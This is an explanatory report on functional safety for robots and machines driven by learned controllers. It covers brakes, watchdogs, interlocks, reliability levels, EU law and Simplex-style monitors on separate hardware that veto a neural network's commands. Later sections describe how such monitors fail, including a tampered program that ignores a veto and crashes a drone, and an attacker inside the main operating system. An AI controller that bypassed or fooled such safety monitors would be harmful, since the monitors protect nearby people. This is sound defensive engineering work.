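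*Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), published by Germany's accident insurers (DGUV), warns that wear or oil can weaken a motor brake until the load sinks or falls. It recommends an automatic test at least once every eight hours or shift, in which the brake has to hold 1.3 times the torque of the load. Where people regularly work underneath, it calls for a second means of holding the load, such as another brake. It adds that a brake can pass the automatic test, which is done at a standstill, and still take longer than before to stop a moving load.

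Emergency stops can wear out some brakes quickly. Beckhoff's *Holding brake* limits brakes closed by permanent magnets rather than springs to 2,000 emergency stops. At ten stops a day, which is plausible while engineers are testing a new learned controller, such a brake would reach that limit in 200 days. Brake wear is another reason DGUV prefers category 1 stops, in which the drive does most of the braking.

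A brake that holds an arm up can also hold it against a trapped person. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* describes a friction clutch in each joint brake, which lets a rescuer move the unpowered arm by pushing hard. The *User Manual* of another robot arm instead describes locking the first three joints after an emergency stop and letting the wrist move freely. This makes pinching less likely, but the manual warns that the tool may sink slowly and injure someone.

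### What remains after the power is gone

Cutting the supply removes only one source of energy. Others are already inside the machine:

| What remains | Example | What deals with it |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | A carriage coasting to a halt | A brake, a bumper or a category 1 stop |
| Gravity | A raised arm | A brake, a counterweight or a mechanical lock |
| Springs | 6.25 joules in a wound-up elastic joint | Unwinding the spring under control |
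| Pressure | Compressed air trapped in a cylinder | A valve that vents the air, plus a lock if the air was holding a load |
| Charge | 157 joules in a drive's capacitors | A resistor that drains them, and a waiting time before repairs |

Some parts must keep their power for the stop to be safe. ISO mentions magnetic chucks, which may drop a workpiece when the current stops. Under the European regulation, a power failure must not cause a machine to drop or throw what it is holding. On a robot arm, whoever fits the gripper often has to ensure this, because the arm's built-in protection may not cover the gripper. Universal Robots warns that its safety system neither protects nor monitors the attached tool.

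### Watchdogs

Unlike an emergency stop, a watchdog timer doesn't need a person to trigger it. It counts down continuously and cuts the power if it reaches zero. The controller prevents this by sending a regular pulse, often called a heartbeat, which restarts the count. The robot-software framework Beam Bots recommends putting the timer on a separate microcontroller, so that the power goes off if the main program crashes or freezes. The European regulation similarly requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time.

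An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels 20 centimetres before a watchdog with a 0.2-second time limit trips. A shorter limit reduces that distance but causes more needless stops when a message is late, particularly over a wireless link.

A watchdog detects only missing heartbeats, so it would not stop a learned controller that commanded a dangerous torque 200 times a second while sending every heartbeat on time. This is the most likely failure of a neural network, because a network takes the same time to compute a bad output as a good one.

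A frozen program can go undetected if a separate background task sends the heartbeat, because that task may keep running. Engineers can avoid this by sending the heartbeat only at the end of each control cycle. They can also withhold it when the command fails a check, preferably one that runs on separate hardware.

### A stop button on a screen

Many robots also have a stop button in their software, but pressing it only sends a request to a program. According to *ros2_control in MoveIt Pro*, PickNik's documentation for its commercial package for running robot arms, the button in the web interface requests a "cooperative stop", which the software handles the next time it steps through its task plan. The package has no emergency stop in software. PickNik tells customers that a safety-rated stop needs a physical chain of an emergency-stop circuit, a safety relay or safety controller, and a contactor.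 This chain removes the drive power whatever the software does.

The package also stops the arm if streamed commands cease for 0.2 seconds, and brakes it before a joint passes its limit. All of the package's automatic checks run inside the loop that updates the motors, so none can act if that loop stalls. The checks also vary with the task. For learned policies that stream joint speeds, PickNik suggests a controller that limits speed and acceleration but doesn't check contact force. The controller for planned movements does check it when its force-responsive mode is on, and by default stops the arm at 45 newtons along any axis.

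A software stop can also be slow. Beam Bots gives each device up to five seconds to shut down, and warns that a busy computer may delay the process by milliseconds to seconds. If the underlying software crashes, the shutdown code never runs.

### Why the emergency stop is only a supplement

ISO classes the emergency stop as a complementary measure, and the European regulation defines it as a backup to other safeguards. Under both, it cannot replace those safeguards, because it does nothing until a person notices the danger, decides to act and reaches the button.

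*A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements* (1987) divides this delay into perceiving, deciding and moving the hand. Perception alone typically took 50 to 200 milliseconds. If all three take half a second, an arm moving at 1 metre per second covers 50 centimetres before the circuit opens. In the model, the person decides under uncertainty, and may press the button for a harmless movement or fail to press it for a dangerous one. This decision is probably harder with a learned controller, whose movements can look odd without being dangerous.

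Based on experiments on unexpected robot movements, *A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) recommended a top speed of 17 centimetres per second for work close to a robot without a dead-man switch, which stops the machine when the operator lets go. The American standard at the time recommended 25 centimetres per second. Both are well below the 42 centimetres per second that the contact formula allowed for a 5-kilogram robot near someone's chest, so a robot can comply with the contact limits and still be too fast for anyone to stop by hand.

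Even a prepared operator has little time to press an emergency stop button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) transcribes, second by second, a clip from a workshop with dancers and robot arms, in which the operator was watching the arm with her hand over the button. At 27 seconds, the arm changed direction and moved quickly towards a dancer's legs. Two seconds later it was close to the dancer's thigh, and the operator pressed the button. The robot stopped in time, but someone in the audience remarked that it had been "very close". A household robot will seldom have an operator with a hand over the button, and often nobody will be in the room.

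ISO also says that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing an emergency stop. That is realistic for a saw, but harder for an arm holding a pan of hot oil or a walking robot that may fall on someone if it loses power. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) fitted an emergency stop to a humanoid's work area but relied mainly on a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side. Anyone who steps through the beams triggers a stop, without having to notice the danger first.

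## Interlocks that act on sensors, and how rarely they may fail

The light curtain is one of five kinds of sensing interlock that are common on automatic machines:

| Interlock | What it senses | What it triggers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard switch | Whether a gate or cover is closed | A stop when the gate opens, and no restart until it closes | Someone already inside when the gate closes |
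| Limit switch | Whether a moving part has reached a set position | A stop, or a block on moving further that way | How fast the part arrives, and who is in its path |
| Light curtain | Anything that breaks a row of infrared beams | A stop | Anyone who reaches over or round the beams, or is already past them |
| Safety-rated speed limit | Speed, from sensors on the motors | A stop above a fixed speed | People, contact force, the sharpness of the tool |
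| Speed-and-separation monitoring | The distance between people and the robot | Slowing, then a stop | Anyone hidden from its scanners or cameras |

The limit switch and the speed limit respond to the machine's own movement, so they act on a bad command whether or not anyone is near. The other three respond to people. The guard switch, for example, does nothing until somebody opens the gate, even if a learned controller is thrashing an arm as wildly as the motors allow.

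A limit switch has to trip early enough for the machine to stop within its safe travel. The 10-kilogram carriage in the last section, moving at 1 metre per second, took 2.5 centimetres to stop under full braking. If the switch and drive take 0.05 seconds to react, the carriage covers another 5 centimetres first, so the switch has to sit at least 7.5 centimetres before the end of the safe travel. For a speed limit, the tool's distance from the joint matters too. When a joint turns at 0.5 radians per second, a tool 20 centimetres from it moves at 0.1 metres per second, and a tool 1 metre from it moves at 0.5 metres per second. To limit the speed of the tool, the safety electronics have to combine the readings from all the joints.

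Light curtains also test their own wiring. A typical curtain holds two output wires at 24 volts while its beams are clear and drops both to zero when something blocks a beam. Periodically, it briefly cuts the voltage on each wire in turn and checks that the voltage falls. If a damaged cable has connected a wire to the 24-volt supply or to the other output, the test fails and the curtain stops the machine.

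### Where a light curtain must stand

A light curtain does not hold anyone back, so it has to stand far enough away that the machine stops before the person arrives. Ding and colleagues quote the formula from ISO 13855, the international standard on placing safeguards:

S = K·T + C

T is the time from when a beam is broken until the machine stops. K is the approach speed the standard assumes, 1,600 millimetres per second for a walking body and 2,000 for a reaching hand, so K·T is how far a person moves in that time. C allows for how far a hand can slip between two beams before something thick enough to be detected breaks one. For a curtain that reliably detects objects d millimetres thick, C is 8(d − 14) millimetres, or zero if that is negative.

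With a stopping time of 0.3 seconds and a 30-millimetre curtain, K·T is 480 millimetres and C is 128, so the curtain has to stand at least 608 millimetres from the nearest dangerous point. K is the walking speed because the higher speed is for curtains within half a metre of the danger. Using a 14-millimetre curtain would remove the 128 millimetres, and every extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 millimetres.

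Most of T is the time it takes to cut the power and brake. In Ding and colleagues' robot cell, the light curtain takes 11 milliseconds, its input module up to 10 and the safety controller up to 40. If a machine with similar electronics has a T of 0.3 seconds, cutting the power and braking take about 240 milliseconds of it. Worn brakes lengthen T, which leaves the curtain too close to the machine even though nothing in the curtain has failed. The same happens if a learned controller moves the arm faster, or with a heavier load, than in the test that measured T. Engineers should measure T at the highest speed and load the machine can reach. A safety-rated speed limit keeps that measurement valid by preventing the arm from moving faster than it did in the test.

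The formula assumes that people walk and the hazard doesn't move. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 900 millimetres in 0.3 seconds. If a mobile robot moves toward the curtain, the distance must also include the robot's travel.

Speed-and-separation monitoring replaces the fixed line with a distance that changes with the robot's speed. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes in another 0.2. It travels 20 centimetres before it stops, and in that time a person walking towards it covers 48. If the sensors may be wrong by 10 centimetres, the robot has to begin stopping when the person is 78 centimetres away. At a quarter of the speed, with the same braking force, the distance shrinks to 37 centimetres. The robot can therefore keep working at a lower speed as someone approaches, and speed up again once they leave.

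*A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best methods of this kind let a robot keep moving with a person about 20 centimetres away. These methods work only if the error and delay in measuring the person's position have known upper bounds. Thumm and colleagues met that condition in their experiments by using a motion-tracking system, which few factories have. Laser scanners and depth cameras can replace it in principle, but someone then has to establish bounds on their error and delay.

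### From a hazard to a required reliability

How reliable an interlock has to be depends on what happens if it fails. ISO 13849-1, the main standard for safety-related controls on machines, grades safety functions from performance level (PL) a, the lowest, to e. A safety function is one complete protective action, such as detecting an open gate, deciding to stop and cutting the power. The designer judges how bad the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could usually get out of the way:

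| Injury | Exposure | Avoidable | Hardly avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare | a | b |
| Slight | Frequent | b | c |
| Serious | Rare | c | d |
| Serious | Frequent | d | e |

An arm that could crush a hand, in a cell that workers reach into all day, needs level d if it moves slowly and predictably, and level e if it doesn't. People are less likely to dodge a movement they did not expect, which is a reason to choose the right-hand column for a learned controller.

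Each level limits the PFHD, the average probability per hour that the function fails in a way that leaves the danger unguarded. The maximums are 10⁻⁴ for level a, 10⁻⁵ for b, 3 × 10⁻⁶ for c, 10⁻⁶ for d and 10⁻⁷ for e.

### Two channels, self-tests and shared faults

A switch that cuts the motor's power and fails dangerously once in a million hours on average has a PFHD of 10⁻⁶, the ceiling for level d. With two in series, both have to fail before the protection is lost. If nobody tests them during a 20-year life, the chance that both have failed by the end is a little under 3%, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Doubling the hardware reduces the failure rate by only a factor of seven, because the first failure can stay hidden for years while the machine relies on one working switch.

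Self-diagnosis makes losing the protection less likely. If the machine checks both switches every eight hours and does not start when one has failed, the protection is lost only if both fail within the same eight hours. The probability of that is about 8 × 10⁻¹² per hour.

This figure holds only if the two switches fail independently, but they share a cabinet, a power supply and a maintenance crew, so a single event can disable both. Ding and colleagues cite a cautious assumption that one dangerous failure in ten is a common-cause failure of this kind. The probability of losing both switches to a common cause is then 10⁻⁷ per hour, over 10,000 times the probability of two independent failures. Once the self-tests are good, nearly all the remaining risk comes from common-cause failures, and a third identical switch would hardly reduce it.

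ISO 13849-1 handles shared faults with a checklist worth up to 100 points, and a redundant design needs 65 to pass. Separating the cables, protecting against voltage surges, and testing for dirt, heat and electrical interference all earn points. Using different technologies in the two channels earns 20, so a design can pass without it. Two identical channels running the same faulty program could reach 65 points and still fail together.

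### A worked chain

Ding and colleagues reproduce a reference calculation by Siemens for an emergency stop, which consists of a button, a safety controller and two contactors. The figures below are PFHD values for the same hardware under ISO 13849-1 and a parallel standard, IEC 62061:

| Part of the chain | ISO 13849-1 | IEC 62061 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the button and its wiring | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
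| Evaluation: the safety controller | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction: two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total per hour | 7.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Total per year of continuous running | 6.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The parts' failure probabilities are added because the function fails if any one part fails. By the ISO method, one machine has about a 1 in 15,500 chance per year of losing its emergency stop unnoticed, and a fleet of 10,000 machines would have about two such failures every three years. Both totals are well inside level e. But the two standards differ by a factor of five on the contactors alone, so a PFHD is useful for sorting designs into grades but shouldn't be read to two decimal places.

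The sum also leaves out human mistakes, because it counts only random hardware faults, such as a contact that welds or a transistor that burns out. If an engineer types a speed limit of 2.5 metres per second instead of 0.25, every component still works and the PFHD stays at 7.4 × 10⁻⁹, but the limit is wrong on every machine from the first day. Errors in the software or in the original idea of the hazard don't change the PFHD either. The standards try to prevent such mistakes through rules on how people specify, review and test a design, because nobody has a failure rate for them. AECL's figure of 10⁻¹¹ for the Therac-25 gave little assurance of safety because it omitted the faults that mattered.

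### When the limit is reached every day

Reliability figures also depend on how often the machine needs the interlock. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has a separate scale for protection needed no more than once a year, such as a high-temperature cut-out on a furnace. It rates these low-demand functions by the average probability that they fail when needed.

A single-channel cut-out with no self-test might fail dangerously once in a million hours. If a technician checks it once a year, a failure stays hidden for half a year on average, and the probability that the cut-out is broken at any given moment is 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2, or 0.0044. If the furnace overheats once in ten years, it will overheat while the cut-out is broken about once in 2,300 years.

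If a learned controller runs the furnace and finds that working right at the limit gives the best results, the cut-out may have to act every day. The same probability of failure would then give an average of 1.6 unprotected overheatings per year. About 99 years out of 100 would have none, and in the remaining year the broken cut-out would let one through every day until someone noticed. Even if someone repaired the cut-out immediately after the first accident, there would be an accident about every 114 years, 20 times as often as the designers calculated, although the cut-out itself had not changed.

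PFHD avoids part of this problem, since it already assumes that a demand will soon follow any dangerous failure. Two assumptions about demand still lie underneath it:

- Contactors wear out by the operation, not by the hour. Suppose 10% of a type fail dangerously within a million operations. The standard then takes the mean time to a dangerous failure as 10 million operations, which is 2,700 years at ten a day but only 19 years at one a minute. At that pace the contactor is also due for replacement after less than two years.
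- One common design uses a single channel with a periodic self-test, and the standard normally requires the test to run at least 100 times as often as the demands. With an hourly test, the calculation holds only if the interlock acts no more than about once in four days.

Frequent stops do have one benefit, which is that each stop also tests the circuit if it has two channels and checks its feedback contacts every time it opens. Where a learned controller trips an interlock often, a redundant circuit that switches electronically, such as safe torque off, is therefore the sensible choice. An ordinary software limit set slightly inside the hard one will reduce the number of trips. Somebody should also count the trips and compare the total with the number in the safety calculation.

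### What ISO 10218:2025 changed

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, required level d with two channels for practically every safety-related control function. The 2025 edition largely drops that blanket rule, as IBF Solutions explains. An annex lists almost every conceivable safety function of a robot installation with a default level for each:

| Safety function | Default level |
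|---|---|
| Emergency stop | c |
| Protective stop, for example from a light curtain | d |
| Stop triggered by an enabling device | d |
| Reduced speed, at most 250 millimetres per second | d |

The emergency stop gets a lower level than the automatic stops, which fits its role as a supplement to them. A designer can depart from a default, but only after a more thorough risk assessment with more paperwork.

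Nelson Shea (2025), who is responsible for compliance at Universal Robots, writes in *Warning! Explicit Content* that the part of the standard covering the robot itself now requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required just a few. She says every manufacturer has gaps to close before the 2011 edition is withdrawn, probably in spring 2027. Much of the new text states what careful readers of the old edition had already inferred.

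The new edition also sorts robots into two classes. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard on a reasonable assessment, and Class II is for all others. *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview by the American standards institute ANSI, mentions a test method for the maximum force of a Class I robot. Class I usually needs only level b, so designers who limit the force of the machine itself can use less reliable safety electronics. Level b still allows a dangerous failure rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour, or nearly 9% per year of continuous running. The lower requirement therefore makes sense only while the robot stays harmless, which it would not with a blade in its gripper.

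Thumm and colleagues object to the reduced-speed rule because it treats any contact below 250 millimetres per second as safe. They point out that heavy robots can exceed the contact-force limits at that speed, and that the rule suits only blunt shapes. Even the 5-kilogram robot in the earlier example had to stay below 230 millimetres per second near a trapped hand.

The standard does not apply to robots in surgery, in space or in consumer products, although ANSI notes that the same principles can apply to them. A household robot with a learned controller therefore falls outside the standard.

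### A learned detector as the interlock's sensor

A light curtain stops the machine whether a worker or a cardboard box interrupts its beams. A neural network that recognises people in camera images could stop it only for the worker. People disagree about whether such a network may be part of the safety function.

NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for this purpose, argues for the approach with the example of an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. Inside a trailer, the forklift's own sensors detect the walls and cargo as obstacles, so it slows to a crawl or stops. In NVIDIA's design, fixed cameras in the building feed a neural network that tracks people and vehicles. While the forklift is in the trailer and the network detects nobody in the loading area, a separate processor with its own power and clock mutes the forklift's onboard safety system. The processor switches the system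 back on if a worker steps into the area or if a monitor detects a blocked camera, failing light or images unlike those in the training data. TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, has inspected the concept.

The separate processor protects against a crashed computer, and the monitor protects against some kinds of bad image. Neither helps if the picture is clear but the network fails to recognise a person in it. Such a miss is more like the mistyped speed limit than a welded contact, because the network will probably repeat it whenever a similar scene occurs. A second network trained on similar pictures may well miss the same person, and separating the cables cannot prevent this common-cause failure.

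A developer needs about 3 million hours of operation without a dangerous miss to show, with 95% confidence, that such misses occur less than once in a million hours, the ceiling for level d. That would take 340 years with one installation, or four months with a thousand. A large company could do it, but the result would hold only for similar buildings, clothing and light, and only until the network is retrained.

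It also matters whether the detector adds protection or removes it. Ding and colleagues gave their robot an extra obstacle stop based on a laser scanner, and left it out of the safety argument because they had not established its reliability. If the scanner misses somebody, that person is no worse protected than without it. When NVIDIA's network misses somebody, the forklift runs with its onboard protection muted. NVIDIA replies in effect that forklifts now stop so often inside trailers that muting is the only way to work efficiently, and that its system mutes the protection in a controlled way. This is a fair argument about productivity but weak evidence of safety. It also comes from a company that helps lead work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, the coming international specification for AI in safety functions, and that inspects products built on its own platform before an outside agency certifies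 them.

### What European law requires

The European Union's machinery regulation from the last section, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), takes a middle course, allowing learned safety components but not letting their makers certify them alone. An amendment in July 2026 left its starting date of 20 January 2027 unchanged. For safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", the manufacturer must have an independent body examine the design, each unit or the manufacturer's whole quality system. The same applies to such systems built into a machine. The maker of a light curtain, by contrast, may assess its own product if it follows the recognised standards.

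The law's definitions don't make clear what "self-evolving" means. On a narrow reading, it covers only systems that keep learning after they are sold, which excludes most detectors because their developers freeze them before sale. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial compliance site, argues that the term also covers behaviour learned during training. That reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a frozen network is just as hard to inspect, but the site's interpretation has no legal authority.

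Several requirements reach beyond safety components to the controls of the machine itself:

- The manufacturer fixes the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may alter settings in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning.
- A machine with self-evolving behaviour must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
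- Such a machine must record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the manufacturer must be able to correct it at any time.

A learned controller that only steers the machine doesn't trigger the independent assessment if a conventional interlock provides the safety function. This gives manufacturers a practical reason to keep the two separate. An end stop or a safety-rated limit switch is also the most convincing way to show that a machine can't leave its movement space.

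The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, was to add further duties for high-risk systems, including rules on training data. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, those duties will not apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, though EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) stresses that the machinery law's own safety requirements still apply during that time. The Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), from Northern Ireland, includes a memorandum in which the British government expects relatively few machines to count as high-risk at present.

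In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026), two officials of the European Trade Union Confederation, object that the change leaves workers without AI-specific safeguards for two years. They imagine a forklift whose learned braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record of why. There is a gap, but it is smaller than they suggest. The same amendment postponed the AI Act's duties for all such products from August 2027 to August 2028, so the duties will apply to machinery only one year later than originally planned. The independent assessment of learned safety components still begins in January 2027. Ståhl and Romani's worry about what the Commission will write is better founded, because nobody has seen the text.

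They are also partly right about the record. From January the law will require this kind of machine to keep data on its safety decisions for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can prove compliance when a national authority asks. The law does not give the forklift driver a right to see the data.

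## Separate hardware that checks the controller's commands

A light curtain or a speed limit responds to one condition, usually by stopping the machine. Another kind of barrier checks each command before the actuators carry it out, and intervenes only when the command would lead to harm. Some fighter jets already have one. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) use the episode to introduce their tutorial on such systems, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The design does not depend on how commands are chosen, so it can also guard against harmful commands from a neural network.

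### The Simplex architecture

A common form of this barrier is the Simplex architecture, which researchers first developed to try out new controllers safely on real machines. It has four parts:

- The complex controller does the machine's actual job. It can be a neural network.
- The trusted controller only keeps the machine safe, for example by braking. It is simple enough for engineers to verify.
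- The monitor compares the machine's state, and often the proposed command, with a safety condition.
- The switch connects one of the two controllers to the actuators.

Engineers have to verify everything except the complex controller, so they can retrain a network without repeating the safety analysis. Hobbs and colleagues still want some evidence that the network itself behaves well, because they see the safeguard as supplementing that evidence, not replacing it.

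### When it is too late to switch

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes admissible states from recoverable ones. A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule. It is recoverable if the trusted controller could take over from it and keep every later state admissible. A car two feet from a wall and heading toward it at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

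For a cart rolling towards a wall, the recoverable set follows from the stopping distance. If the cart moves at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at a rate a, it can still stop when its distance d from the wall satisfies

d ≥ v·t + v²/(2a)

At 2 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.05 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the cart rolls 0.1 metres before the brakes act and 0.5 metres while they do, so the monitor must act at least 0.6 metres from the wall. If it acts at 0.5 metres, the cart hits the wall at about 0.9 metres per second.

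In practice the monitor has to switch earlier, because the network may speed up the cart between checks. Suppose the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the motor can accelerate the cart at 4 metres per second squared. If the monitor finds nothing wrong at one check, the cart may accelerate for 0.15 seconds before the brakes act. It would then have covered 0.35 metres and reached 2.6 metres per second, and it would need another 0.85 metres to stop. A monitor that ignores the proposed command would therefore have to switch at 1.2 metres, twice the original distance.

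A monitor that reads the command can wait longer before switching controllers. In one method that Abdi and colleagues describe, the monitor calculates what would happen if the complex controller acted for one more interval and the trusted controller then took over. If any resulting state is inadmissible, the monitor switches to the trusted controller immediately. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) uses the same kind of rule for a neural controller and also retrains that controller while the machine runs.

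Few machines have a recoverable set as simple as the cart's. For a walking robot or an aircraft, engineers can calculate a region in advance and store it, which makes the check fast. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that this region may be far smaller than the true set. The alternative is to simulate the trusted controller's response in every cycle and check that it brings the machine to a safe state, such as rest. This permits more movement but needs more computing power and depends on an accurate prediction.

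Simulation also relaxes the requirements on the trusted controller. If the controller fails to find a new escape route, the machine can follow the last one that passed the check. Even a neural network could then propose escape routes, as long as verified code checks each one.

### Switching or adjusting

Simplex replaces an unsafe command entirely, while many safety filters change it as little as possible. Suppose the cart is 30 centimetres from the wall and the network requests 2 metres per second. A Simplex monitor would reject the request and apply the brakes. Such a filter would reduce the requested speed to about 1.36 metres per second, the highest speed at which the cart can still stop in that distance.

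Switching can also make a machine jerk back and forth. The cart brakes and soon slows enough to be recoverable, so the network regains control, accelerates, and triggers the brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter and note that it can wear out actuators. One remedy is to keep the trusted controller in control until the machine is well inside the safe region. The F-16 system holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course, and some designs wait for a person to hand control back.

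Filters avoid most of this, but they need more computation. With the control barrier functions from the first section, the computer usually must solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle. Predictive safety filters, which Gao and colleagues also describe, check whether a safe backup route would remain after the command. If not, they search for the closest command that would leave one. For the cart, a switching monitor needs only a little arithmetic and a comparison, which a small separate chip can do and an engineer can test thoroughly. Switching is therefore easier to build as a physical barrier, though a filter makes the machine run more smoothly.

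A designer can also combine a learned check with a simple one. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a learned model to rank possible actions, then applies a safety shield outside the learned part. A bad ranking can waste time but cannot override the shield.

Both approaches have to avoid needless interventions. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot indicated that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore measured when pilots would pull up on their own, and set the system to act with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. An engineer might choose a more cautious setting on paper, but that could lead pilots to switch the system off and lose its protection.

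### Why the monitor needs its own hardware

Early versions of Simplex ran all the parts as programs on one computer. They protected against a bad command from the complex controller, but an operating system crash could stop the monitor and the trusted controller too. The motors might then keep executing the last command with nothing to correct it.

System-Level Simplex moves the monitor and the trusted controller to an FPGA, a separate chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for a particular task. In *S3A*, Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2012) built a version to balance an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless a motor keeps moving its base. They designed it to keep the pendulum safe even if an attacker took full control of the main computer's operating system. This assumes that nobody can tamper with the FPGA, so only authorised engineers may access it.

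Their FPGA also timed the control program and could detect a change in running time as small as 0.6 microseconds, a possible sign of altered code. This would be less useful with a neural network, because running times on the hardware that speeds up large networks often vary by far more than that.

A separate board adds cost, weight and power consumption. One cheaper alternative is to restart the whole computer when something goes wrong. *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues, 2018) describes a design in which a hardware watchdog restarts the computer if the trusted programs miss a deadline, and the computer reloads clean software from read-only memory. The researchers cut the restart time from seconds to less than 250 milliseconds by stripping down the start-up procedure. They applied the method to a simulated pendulum and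 a three-axis laboratory helicopter, and tested it by injecting faults into the control program and the operating system.

The machine has to remain safe during the restart, when nothing is controlling it and the actuators hold the last command. The monitor may therefore approve a command only if the machine would still be recoverable a quarter of a second later. At 2 metres per second, the cart would roll another 0.5 metres in that time, so the monitor would have to act 1.1 metres from the wall instead of 0.6. The method can't be used on some machines because they have no state in which they would stay safe through a restart. It also assumes that a fault stops the trusted programs from issuing commands but never makes them issue a wrong one, and that the computer runs long enough after each restart for the trusted controller to act.

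The other option is to isolate the monitor from the network on one chip. A small program called a hypervisor divides the processor cores and memory between two operating systems, one for the network and one for the monitor. It can also reserve memory bandwidth so a busy network doesn't slow the monitor down. Jagtap and colleagues caution that most commercial chips were not designed for strong isolation. On some, a fault in a core with the highest privileges could change the power or clock settings of the entire chip.

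The table shows whether the protection would survive various events:

| Design | Harmful command from the network | Crash of the main operating system | Attacker in the main operating system | Loss of the main chip's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on one processor | Yes | No | No | No |
| One processor that restarts | Yes | Yes, if the machine can wait | Not assured | No |
| Two isolated systems on one chip | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the attacker also defeats the isolation | No |
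| Monitor and trusted controller on a separate chip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a separate supply |

Losing power matters less for a cart with a spring-applied brake, so isolation on one chip may be good enough. A drone needs working electronics to stay in the air, so the separate chip and power supply are more valuable.

### A test on two real machines

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, used two machines to test isolation within a single chip. The chip, AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, combines several processor cores with programmable circuits. A hypervisor ran the neural network in one domain and the monitor and trusted controller in the other. Only the trusted domain could send commands to the motors.

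One machine was an inverted pendulum on a rotating arm. The monitor calculated an index that was 0 when the pendulum was balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable set. The monitor switched to the trusted controller when the index passed 1 and returned control to the network only when the index fell below 0.1, which prevented rapid switching between the two. When the researchers gave the pendulum a strong push, the network drove it towards a fall, and the trusted controller brought it back.

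The slowest of 10,000 measured responses took 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control cycle, and 10,000 cycles cover only 40 seconds of running. A later response need not be dangerous, because the monitor also checks whether the network's output is fresh and can switch if it is not. A more serious gap is that the monitor checks the pendulum's current state without predicting the next one. Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of stability requires this prediction. They left it out because computing time was short and their estimate of the recoverable set was cautious, and they saw no failures from its absence.

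The other machine was a wheeled rover that drove along a corridor using a camera and a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. The trusted domain used only the lidar. As the rover approached an obstacle, the trusted controller limited its speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and then stopped it until a person allowed it to continue. In tests with a wall or obstacle ahead, the rover stopped in time even when the network's domain commanded close to the top speed of 3 metres per second. When someone threw a cardboard box into the rover's path, the trusted controller commanded a stop within one 100-millisecond lidar cycle.

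The researchers also imitated an attack by doubling the network's speed commands. The rover began to weave, and the trusted controller slowed it whenever it came too close to a wall. The rover finished the course without a safety stop. This shows that the speed limits work, but it did not test the isolation, since nobody tried to break out of the network's domain.

Protection was also weaker at the sides than at the front. The corridor was only about two metres wide, so the researchers chose small side margins to avoid constant stops. They justified this partly by the network's normal limit of 1 metre per second, which the barrier does not enforce. The simulated attack removed that limit, and one successful run at double speed is little evidence that the margins are still wide enough.

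### Where the veto takes effect

A monitor on its own chip can't block commands that reach the motors without passing through it. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation of drones and a ground vehicle. A safety monitor vetoed any command when a drone came within 10 metres of an obstacle. In the first arrangement, the program that issued the flight commands was also responsible for obeying the veto. When the researchers replaced that program with a tampered version that ignored the veto, the drone hit a building at almost 5 metres per second in all ten runs.

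They then placed an independent gate between that program and the autopilot, and the gate forwarded only approved commands. The drone stopped about 6 metres from the building in all ten runs. The monitor and its rules were the same in both arrangements. Because there were only ten runs, the true collision rate with the gate could be as high as 28%, by the researchers' calculation. All the programs also ran on one computer, so the experiment supports putting the gate there but can't show that separate hardware would keep working if that computer failed.

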